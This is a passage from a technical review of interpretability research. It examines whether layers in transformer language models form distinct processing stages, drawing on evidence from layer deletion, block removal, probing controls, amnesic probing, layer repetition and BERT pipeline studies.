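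Deleting a layer can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. They may fail for that reason rather than because the inputs lack necessary information. A common remedy, which would also suit massive activations, is to replace the deleted update with its average over many texts. Lad and colleagues replaced it with zero so that their deletions would be comparable with their swaps. Their results for the first layer are therefore particularly hard to interpret, since deleting it changes the input to every later layer in this way.

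The effect of deleting a layer depends on both how much that layer would have written and how strongly later layers respond to a change of a given size. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) separated these two quantities in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, comparing early and final versions of Pythia-160M in six training runs.

| Measurement | Early in training | End of training |
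|---|---|---|
| Size of missing update, relative to the stream | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Change in predictions after deletion | 0.072 | 0.122 |
| Change in predictions after a disturbance of matched size | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change in predictions and is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Deleting a layer did far more damage at the end of training because the layers made larger updates. Later layers had become slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of the same relative size. OLMo-2 7B showed a different balance between update size and sensitivity, so researchers have to measure both in each model. Tao and colleagues found no evidence of compensation specific to the missing update, though their experiments don't rule it out.

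### Removing whole blocks

A model may work without any one layer of a stage but fail without the whole block. This can happen when the layers share their work, because the remaining layers can compensate for a missing one. Removing single layers therefore gives little evidence about whether the stage is necessary.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 shortened versions of four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They divided most of the models into groups of two layers and removed every possible combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model). For a pair of groups i and j, they calculated an interaction:

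interaction = cost(i and j) − cost(i) − cost(j)

In each model, removing any one of three to five groups, usually including the first ones, more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two nearby groups together increased loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. This positive interaction faded over about 3 to 6 layers of distance and was near zero beyond about 10 layers.

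Drift can produce a positive interaction too. In network C, removing one layer raises the final error by 0.0625, and removing two raises it by 0.1875, more than twice as much. But any two layers in that network interact equally, however far apart they are. The weakening of the interaction with distance therefore counts against uniform drift and suggests that nearby layers do related work.

This fading is weaker evidence for stages, because work that changed gradually with depth would produce it too. If there is a boundary, two groups on the same side of it should interact more than two groups equally far apart on opposite sides. Su and colleagues averaged over all pairs at each distance, so their published curves can't show this difference, but their data could be used to test for it.

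They also tested possible explanations for the interaction. It persisted when they replaced each missing update with its average, so unfamiliar inputs don't account for it. Self-repair doesn't account for it either, because the share of a missing update that later layers restored was barely related to the interaction. Similarity between the two groups' updates helped predict the interaction in two models, but only weakly in the third and not at all in the fourth.

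When four or more groups were combined, the least harmful combination was never a single unbroken block. For six groups of Llama-3.1-8B, the best block gave a perplexity 190% higher than the best combination overall. Part of that gap arises because the best combination was chosen from 8,008 ways to pick six groups out of 16, and only 11 of those are unbroken blocks, so the pairwise interactions are cleaner evidence.

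The result reversed when the researchers repaired the gap. For each missing run, they fitted a single linear map that lets the layer before the gap supply roughly what the run would have added. A block, or a block plus one short run, was then usually the best choice. With 12 of its 32 layers gone, Llama-3.1-8B reached a perplexity of 35.1 at best, compared with 84.2 without repair and 13.7 for the full model. The later layers need something from the missing run, but a linear map can provide a large part of it. The damage that remains after repair is therefore a better guide than the unrepaired damage to how much the run's own step-by-step computation matters.

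Whether a block is necessary also depends on the task. The table shows two ways of removing 8 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, both with linear repair. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| A block of deep layers | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| Layers chosen to keep perplexity low, including middle ones | 22.6 | 27.0% |

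Removing the deep block of layers nearly tripled perplexity but hardly affected the multiple-choice test score. Removing the other set of layers raised perplexity less but reduced the score almost to chance, although the model still mostly answered with one of the four letters. The deep layers seem to matter for matching the exact probabilities of text, as Csordás and colleagues also concluded, while some middle layers seem to matter for finding the answer. A claim that a stage is necessary should therefore specify the task that requires it.

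Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, propose a boundary based on multiple-choice answers. They used the logit lens to measure the margin by which the correct option leads its strongest rival, averaged over questions. The margin was negative in early layers and crossed zero at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before the crossing the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. They then removed layers one at a time, always taking the one that changed its input least. The first layers removed were in the Decisive Phase, and performance held up until the removals reached the Silent Phase, when it collapsed. Models with a later crossing tolerated fewer removals (correlation −0.96).

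Drift would produce the same correlation. Suppose the margin starts at −18 and each of 32 layers adds 1, so that it crosses zero at layer 18 and ends at 14. Removing any 13 layers leaves the margin positive, so the model still favors the correct answer, while removing any 15 makes it negative. If the margin crossed zero later, removing fewer layers would be enough to make it negative. The order of removal is also a problem, because the Silent Phase lost layers only after the Decisive Phase had lost many. A fairer test would remove equally long runs of layers from each phase of the intact model.

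In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated every possible run of adjacent layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy collapsed when the skipped or repeated run included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers from layer 25 on did little harm. Both depths matched boundaries in a map of how similar the layers' predictions were. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy. A stage account predicts this behaviour, though the evidence comes from one model and one test.

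The collapse at the layer 6 boundary could instead come from disturbing a massive activation, a value that is nearly the same for every text. Westerhoff and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 6 is the model's seventh, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP of the seventh layer creates the massive activations in Qwen3 8B. Skipping a run of layers that includes this one removes the massive activation, and repeating the run may add it twice. Garcia, who also counts from zero, had to exclude three pairs of neighbouring layers in this model because copying weights between them gave no finite result, and two of those pairs included layer 6. Researchers could test this explanation by skipping the same runs while writing the usual massive activation back into the first token's stream. The explanation doesn't apply to the boundary at layer 25, because no massive activation appears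 or disappears there.

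## Does each proposed stage do its own kind of work?

Skipping or repeating layers can show that a model depends on them, but not whether they do a different kind of work from the layers around them, as functional specialisation requires.

### The double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they use the effects of injuries to infer what parts of the brain do. Their best test is the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task P but spares task Q, and damage to another part does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

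Half of this pattern is not enough, because one task may simply be harder than the other. Suppose a model has a single all-purpose process, and removing layers weakens it. Accuracy on the hard task falls in proportion to the strength of the process, while accuracy on the easy task stays at 95% until the strength drops below 50. These numbers are invented:

| Layers removed | Strength of process | Hard task | Easy task |
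|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 95% |
| Block Y | 80 | 72% | 95% |
| Block X | 60 | 54% | 95% |
| Both | 40 | 36% | 76% |

Neither block specialises in anything. Block X seems to specialise in the hard task because removing it lowers the score on that task by 36 points and doesn't lower the score on the easy one.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that a single process can't produce the full pattern if strengthening the process never lowers the score on either task. If the model without X does worse on P than the model without Y, then removing X must have left the process weaker than removing Y did. If the model without X also does better on Q, then removing X must have left the process stronger, which contradicts the first conclusion.

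The proof works by comparing the two damaged models with each other, not with the intact one. The same comparison shows that Henson's single process is not two separate ones, although it seemed to pass the test of separate modifiability, because one of his two altered conditions scores lower than the other on both measures.

A double dissociation doesn't by itself show that two parts are separate modules. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks that share almost all their mechanisms. If each task also needs one small component of its own, damage to those two components produces a perfect double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a neural network that reads words. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to another mainly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway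 could cause either problem. A researcher who picks two striking cases out of many can therefore find a double dissociation even without separate modules.

Lesion studies of language models support both warnings. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal produces errors like those of different aphasias (language disorders caused by brain damage). The sets for different aphasias in one model mostly shared more heads than expected by chance, although ties in the ranking of heads added to the overlap. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared its targeted lesions with random ones to rule out general disruption. Different kinds of work also don't have to happen at different depths. Every layer contains both attention and an MLP, and *Artificial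 Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaging attention causes different symptoms from damaging MLPs.

Stages have a further difficulty with this test, because later stages depend on earlier ones. The four-layer networks A and B show the problem, with s = 1:

| Layers removed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |

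Network A passes perfectly, although its first two layers aren't a stage. Network B does have a stage but shows only half of the pattern, because layers 3 and 4 have nothing to work on when a is zero. We can fix this by removing layers 1 and 2 but restoring a to its usual value before layer 3 runs. b then reaches 1, which shows that layers 3 and 4 can still do their own work.

Su and colleagues' repaired versions of Llama-3.1-8B come close to this design, because a linear map replaced part of what the missing layers would have written. Their results meet the standard of the proof, since removing a deep block harmed text prediction more than removing a scattered set of layers did, but harmed multiple-choice answers far less. No single all-purpose process can explain that reversal, so the layers differ in what they contribute. But the scattered set is not a run of adjacent layers, so the result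 doesn't show where one kind of work ends and another begins.

### The functional evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues support their four stages with several measurements of what layers contain and do. Most show that information is present, or that one type of component is concentrated at a particular depth.

| Evidence | Where it appears | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to nearby tokens | Strongest in early layers | Concentration of a type of attention |
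| Subword-joining heads | Early layers | Concentration of a component type |
| Word-sense probe | Most accurate at mid-depth | Information is present |
| Prediction neurons | From mid-depth, with a peak near 85% | Concentration of a component type |
| Suppression neurons | Last few layers | Concentration of a component type |
| Repeating blocks of layers | Later half | An effect on the output |

To measure local attention, Lad and colleagues calculated the share of each token's attention that goes to the tokens just before it. This share falls gradually with depth. Attention sinks, such as the first token, could cause part of the fall by drawing weight away from nearby tokens. Suppose an early head gives 60% of its attention to nearby tokens. If a later head sends half of its attention to the first token but divides the rest in the same way, its share for nearby tokens is only 30%. Calculating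 the shares without the first token would remove this effect.

The subword-joining heads are more specific. The researchers compared sequences of 16 tokens whose last four tokens form one word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that don't end in such a word. In Pythia 2.8B, a head in layer 2 attends from the last token of the word to its earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. It doesn't do this in the other sequences. This is a plausible mechanism for assembling words, but an attention pattern doesn't show that later layers use the result. Deleting the head and comparing the damage for multi-token and single-token words would test that.

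The word-sense probe predicts whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The logit lens shows that the model's next-token prediction is still very uncertain at the peak, and Lad and colleagues infer that the model represents the word's meaning but hasn't yet used it for prediction. However, nearby layers may already be using the meaning in a way the logit lens doesn't detect. The later fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mark the end of a stage, because later layers have to prepare the next-token prediction in the same residual stream, and what they add may make the meaning harder for a linear probe to read.

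Lad and colleagues identify prediction neurons from the model's weights alone. They multiply a neuron's output weights by the final output matrix to get its direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. This method detects only neurons whose output is already in the format of the final output, so it would miss an early neuron that promotes a token in a format that later layers translate. The rising count may therefore partly reflect a change of format, like the late surge in the logit lens.

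Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. A change of format can't explain this reversal as easily, since it should reveal both types equally. The reversal is the best neuron evidence, and it supports a distinct final stage.

Lad and colleagues also trained probes on 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better. The neurons carry this information, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's output depends on them.

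Repeating layers is the only intervention in the table. The researchers ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. In the later half of a model, this lowered the prediction's entropy, meaning the model became more certain. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The researchers interpret this as sharpening. But any layer that raises the leading token's score will raise it further when it runs twice, so gradual refinement could have the same effect.

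### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

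They tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The first two rows below compare two probes on the same layer, and the third applies the simpler probe to the next layer.

| Probe | Layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

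The MLP probe can memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. The comparison between layers matters more for stage claims. Accuracy is higher at layer 1 but selectivity is higher at layer 2, so a depth profile would peak at a different layer depending on the measure. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may do better only because probes can identify words more easily there. The same bias could affect evidence for the surface-to-semantic transition, because probes on early layers will score well on any property they can memorise word by word. Lad and colleagues' word-sense task largely avoids this, since the target word is the same in both sentences.

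Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe can do well on the random labels because the representation helps, rather than because the probe can memorise a lot. The paper's own method reached 74.5% on the control task and so looked unselective, which contradicted its other tests. According to Barez and colleagues, low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe used, not that the property is absent.

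A better control tests for a specific shortcut that could explain a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

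### Amnesic probing

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed such information to test whether a model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how well the model still predicted words, and compared this with the effect of deleting an equal number of random directions.

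Their model was BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The results below come from its last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
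| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could read where phrases start from BERT's representations, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. That would make sense, because information stays in the residual stream after its last use unless a layer deletes it.

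They then removed properties from one layer at a time. When the word was hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the final layer, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end. When the word was visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, a drop of 41 points. Probe accuracy across layers therefore did not show where the property mattered, which also depended on whether the word was hidden.

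The method removes only as much of the target property as a linear probe can find, and it may also remove properties correlated with it. Later layers can also rebuild what was removed. When the words were visible, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from a later layer lowered them by 17 to 46. The ability to work out a word's part of speech may lie mainly in the first half of BERT, but drift would produce the same pattern, because an early removal leaves more layers in which to rebuild the property.

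This test would be useful for Lad and colleagues' word-sense probe. If the middle layers compute word meanings that later layers use, removing the word-sense directions at the layer where the probe's accuracy peaks should harm predictions that depend on word sense more than removing random directions does.

### Repeating layers

Repeating layers, unlike deleting them, tests whether doing the same work again improves the answer. In posts from March 2026, David Noel Ng reported that repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, improved its performance, but repeating a single layer almost never did. Ng concludes that the middle of the model contains discrete circuits that each need several layers to complete an operation, so repeating one layer repeats only part of the operation.

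Repeating one layer worked worse than repeating seven, which suggests that the seven layers do something together. Repeating a run of layers feeds the run's output back into its first layer, and the longer the run, the less that output resembles the layer's usual input. If unfamiliar input were the main influence, repeating one layer should have worked better.

But the gains from single layers could also have been too small to detect. If each of the seven layers contributed a seventh of the improvement, most single-layer tests would show no clear gain. Comparing the gain from the whole run with the sum of the seven separate gains would distinguish the two explanations. The search is also a concern because an 80-layer model has 3,240 possible runs of adjacent layers. The best score among so many will be partly due to luck, so the winning run also needs to do well on new questions.

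Ng's results for a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, fit the idea of discrete multi-layer circuits less well. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the model's score on a measure of emotional intelligence by 0.0945, which is 94% of the 0.1009 gain from the best configuration. Layer 33 might contain a complete operation, but that would mean a useful operation doesn't need several consecutive layers.

The alternative is that many mechanisms share the middle layers and start and end at different depths. Repeating a run of layers then repeats some mechanisms completely and others in part, and the best run is the one where the benefits most outweigh the harm. This view can explain both of Ng's results, but it could also explain almost any other result, so it needs a test that it could fail. If a run is one discrete circuit, the gain should collapse when the run starts or ends one layer too early or too late.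 The order of repetition should also matter, because running layers 5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7 would repeat the whole operation and running 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 would not. If mechanisms overlap, the gain should decline gradually as the edges move, and different tasks should have different best runs.

For now, the overlapping account seems more likely. The layer 33 result is evidence against needing a complete run, and the useful layers lie at different depths. Westerhoff and colleagues found gains in the middle of Qwen3-8B, while Lad and colleagues found them near the end of their models. Ng holds that repeating early layers isn't useful. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) report in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* that repeating the first layers once or twice often improves performance considerably, but they repeated only the attention part, so this doesn't directly contradict Ng.

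### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers make guesses and later layers refine them. They applied a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the last. Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early predictions.

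The guesses may come from the lens rather than from the model. Researchers train the lens to match the model's final predictions, so when it has little information, it does best by guessing common tokens. Gupta and colleagues trained a lens that learned 1,000 times less often from the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early guesses. This rules out one kind of training bias, but even without that bias, an accurate lens with little information would favour common tokens. The finding therefore shows that early layers contain little information about the next token, which we would also expect from drift.

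On multiple-choice questions, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rise to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the model, and the model settles on one of them in the second half. To test this division, the researchers took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and patched it into the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

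Drift can also produce this switch. Suppose each of 32 layers reads the surrounding text and adds one unit of support for the options that fit it. A patch after layer 10 brings in 10 units for "positive" or "negative", and the remaining layers add 22 for the letters, so the model answers with a letter. A patch after layer 20 brings in 20 units and the remaining layers add only 12, so the model answers with "positive" or "negative". The answer changes abruptly around layer 16 even though every layer does the same work. Better evidence for a separate stage is that the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options on top, since uniform drift gives no reason to expect those two depths to match.

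### Composition and preservation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that middle layers turn information about tokens into abstract relations, while outer layers mainly preserve that information and pass it on. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every generated token and compared the heads in pairs. A head's composition score measures information that is available only from two heads together and remains so at the next token. Its preservation score measures information that each head in a pair carries on its own and continues to carry.

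In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heads with more composition than preservation were mostly in the middle layers. But these scores describe how the lengths of outputs vary from one token to the next, not what the heads write or how one layer transforms another's result. The middle region also becomes pronounced only when attention is included, since scores from the MLPs alone change gradually with depth.

Zhang and colleagues' probes provide better evidence. They wrote the same pattern with two separate vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They then trained a probe for the pattern on one vocabulary and tested it on the other. They applied the probe to each layer's update instead of the residual stream, so accumulation alone can't explain the result. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to read and the token's identity became harder to read. They call this a double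 dissociation. It shows that no single factor, such as the size of the update, controls both results, but it concerns what probes can read, not the effects of damaging the model.

In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing composition-oriented heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it moderately, and removing preservation-oriented heads lowered it least. This shows that composition-oriented heads matter more for the reasoning tested. Showing that preservation-oriented heads have a different role would require a task, perhaps copying text, where removing them lowers accuracy more than removing composition-oriented heads does.

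### Models built from repeated blocks

A gain from repeating layers can be easier to interpret in depth-grown models, because their blocks are known in advance. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied models grown by duplicating blocks of four layers in the middle. Repeating one such block in the finished models increased their accuracy at copying words by up to a factor of two. One extra pass gave most of the gain, and more than two often did harm. A model with ordinary training rarely benefited.

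The repetition test can therefore detect real blocks. But these blocks began as copies, and the contribution of attention still rises and falls in a four-layer cycle, which again suggests that the blocks do similar work. If so, a gain from repetition indicates an operation that the model can reuse, as in iterative inference, rather than a specialised stage.

Kapl and colleagues also trained looped models, which run the same layers several times with the same weights. Two of these models each have 12 distinct layers and make 24 layer passes. The first model runs all 12 layers twice. The second runs the first four layers once, the next four layers four times and the last four once, so it reserves layers for the beginning and the end.

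| Measure | All 12 layers twice | Separate first and last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| Questions with a source text | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| Questions from memory | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 44.7 | 47.5 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 42.4 | 43.5 |
| Maths word problems | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 41.2 | 39.9 |

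The second design did better on six of the seven measures. If every depth needed the same kind of work, reserving layers for the two ends should bring no advantage. The designs also differ in how often they repeat each layer, so the reserved layers may not explain the whole advantage. Still, the result supports specialised work at both ends of the network, where Lad and colleagues' interventions also did the most damage. It doesn't support a boundary within the middle, where the second design runs the same four layers four times. An ordinary model with 24 distinct layers reached a lower loss, 1.96, but it also had many more weights, so its advantage doesn't show that the middle layers need to do different kinds of work.

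## Does the boundary stay in place across models, training seeds and inputs?

Most of the experiments described so far used one trained copy of each model. A boundary in that copy might come from the general design of transformers, from the training data, or from the seed. Researchers have to decide what counts as the same boundary before they can look for it elsewhere.

### What should stay constant

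Suppose a 32-layer model has a boundary after layer 8. The claim that a 64-layer model has the same boundary could mean four different things:

| What stays constant | Prediction for the 64-layer model |
|---|---|
| Absolute layer | The boundary comes after layer 8 |
| Relative depth | The boundary comes after layer 16 |
| Order | The same kind of work comes first, wherever the boundary falls |
| Existence | The same two kinds of work occupy separate runs of layers, in either order |

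Existing results suggest different answers about whether the boundary stays at a fixed layer or a fixed relative depth across models. Lombardo and colleagues found that the first phase barely lengthens in deeper Qwen2.5 models, which is consistent with a fixed layer. However, Csordás and colleagues found that the layers of two models matched best at equal relative depth.

A stage claim predicts that if later layers use a stage's result, the stage comes before them in every model that works the same way. It doesn't predict where the stage starts or how many layers it takes up. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes a similar view of attention heads. Heads in two models might correspond in function, position, when they appear in training, relations to other components, or location in weight space. Trott argues that probably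 only function is strictly necessary.

Agreement between similar models about where a boundary falls is weak evidence that it marks a change in function. Two models that differ only in their training seeds share an architecture, a training objective and nearly all their data, so any side effect of these will appear in both, including the apparent early phase that uniform updates across layers can produce. Small models can also agree by chance. A six-layer model has only five places for a boundary, so two boundaries placed at random will fall within one layer of each other 52% of the time.

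Finding the boundary at different layers is weak evidence against a stage. If we give network B from the four-layer example a new first layer that leaves its input unchanged, the boundary moves from layer 2 to layer 3, but the network still computes the same result in the same way.

### The BERT pipeline

Researchers have tested one claim of this kind more thoroughly than any other. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed two versions of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers, for information that older language software extracted in a series of steps. They found it in roughly the traditional order:

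1. Part of speech
2. Parsing (how words combine into phrases and depend on one another)
3. Types of named entity, such as person or organisation
4. Semantic roles (who did what to whom)
5. Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing)

The order was similar in both versions, and the information for each task sat at about the same relative depth.

They used two measures of depth. For the centre of gravity, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers. The weights s(l) are learned along with the probe and add up to one:

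centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Both measures are averages, so they can differ between two tasks that use almost the same layers. Here is an invented example with 20 layers:

| | Task P | Task Q |
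|---|---|---|
| Weight on each of layers 1–10 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Weight on each of layers 11–20 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Centre of gravity | 10 | 11 |

The centres of gravity of P and Q are one layer apart, although 90% of their weight overlaps. With precise measurements, P would come before Q every time, but no boundary separates them.

The expected layer can exaggerate a difference even more. Suppose P's score improves by 10 points at layer 1 and not at all afterwards, while Q's improves by 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 20. P's expected layer is 1 and Q's is (8 × 1 + 2 × 20)/10 = 4.8, even though most of the improvement on both tasks comes at layer 1.

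Drift can also produce a stable order. Suppose every layer adds one unit of evidence about every property, and a probe needs 3 units to recognise a part of speech but 9 to resolve a coreference. Part of speech will then become readable at layer 3 and coreference at layer 9 for every seed, even though each layer does the same thing. A stable order may therefore show only that some properties are harder to read than others.

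### The pipeline in other languages

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, looked for the pipeline in BERTje, a Dutch model, and mBERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. They gave both models Dutch text from six datasets and trained probes for part of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities and coreference.

The tasks came in roughly the same order as in English. BERTje and mBERT both have 12 layers, but mBERT's weights always peaked in an earlier layer, so the order of the tasks was more stable than their position. The curves for part of speech and dependencies were much the same for Wikipedia text as for news.

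In a closer look at part of speech, de Vries and colleagues trained a separate probe on the embeddings and on each of the 12 layers in both models, 26 probes in all. For 85% of the words and punctuation marks in the test set, every probe was correct. The part of speech could therefore usually be read from the embedding, so no particular layer had to compute it.

The remaining 1,720 cases followed several patterns that a single average depth for part of speech hides. Scores for word classes with fixed membership, such as pronouns, mostly rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in later layers. In one sentence, BERTje's probes misclassified the Dutch word for "but" at layers 4, 5 and 10 and classified it correctly at all the others.

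### Does the evidence support a pipeline?

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argued that the evidence for such a pipeline in BERT is inconclusive. They began by testing the published results statistically. Across Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the pipeline order correlated very strongly with the expected layer (0.93) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (0.32, which could easily be chance with so few tasks).

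They also questioned what the expected layer means. Every task improved most at one of the first four layers, and six of the eight improved most at layer 1. The supposedly late tasks differed mainly in that their gains were spread more evenly over the network. In a 24-layer model, a task that improves equally at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, although it has no special connection with the middle. A high expected layer can therefore mean that the gains are spread out rather than late. This objection is serious because it removes much of the support that the stronger correlation seemed to give.

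Niu and colleagues then examined a related claim by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues (2019) that BERT's lower layers hold surface information, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. They built a probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and token position, separately for every sentence. They ran it on ten tasks in the 12-layer BERT, with 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training, which gave 600 results per task.

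The table shows how well the layers matched the proposed order according to Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Data | All three levels | Syntax and meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each task in Jawahar and colleagues' results | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Top layer for each task with GridLoc | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Surface tasks, such as judging a sentence's length, depend on lower layers, which fits the first part of a surface-to-semantic transition. But the results show no clear boundary between syntax and meaning. This is weaker evidence against a boundary than it seems, because Niu and colleagues agree that some of the "semantic" tasks, such as finding whether the subject is singular or plural, are arguably syntactic. If so, the two groups of tasks would overlap however BERT was organised.

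The layer that GridLoc weighted most heavily also varied from sentence to sentence. In a task to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.2 layers under one seed and 0.8 under another. The token positions the probe attended to were steadier. To identify a sentence's tense, for instance, it usually attended to the verb at every layer. The exception was a task about the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, where it attended to prepositions at about layer 3 on average and to nouns at about layer 7.

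The seeds and training rounds in this experiment apply to the probe, while BERT itself stayed the same. The variation between seeds is therefore measurement noise and doesn't show whether a separately trained BERT would have the same pipeline.

Tenney and colleagues themselves reported that the order varies between sentences. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes' predictions for the semantic role of "toronto" settled by layer 2 or 3, but their predictions for its entity type changed from a place to an organisation (a sports team) over layers 3 to 7. They concluded that BERT often revises low-level decisions using higher-level information. Their pipeline describes an average order, so reversals in single sentences don't refute it.

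But this answer weakens the claim that the pipeline consists of stages. If the same layers identify entities in one sentence and semantic roles in another, they don't do one kind of work. The average order seems real, since it also appeared in Dutch, but it is as consistent with drift or a cascade with overlapping processes as with separate stages.

### Models trained again from new seeds

Testing whether the order depends on the training run requires retraining the model itself. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed five copies of BERT, trained from different seeds, at 58 checkpoints each (versions saved during training). The nine probing tasks ranged from part of speech to whether one sentence follows from another.

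Each task's centre of gravity varied little between seeds, but the directions that the probes used differed by more than 80 degrees, where 90 would mean that they had nothing in common. This is expected, because nothing in training forces two copies to use the same direction for the same property. Finding a task at a similar depth across seeds therefore doesn't show that the models represent it in the same way.

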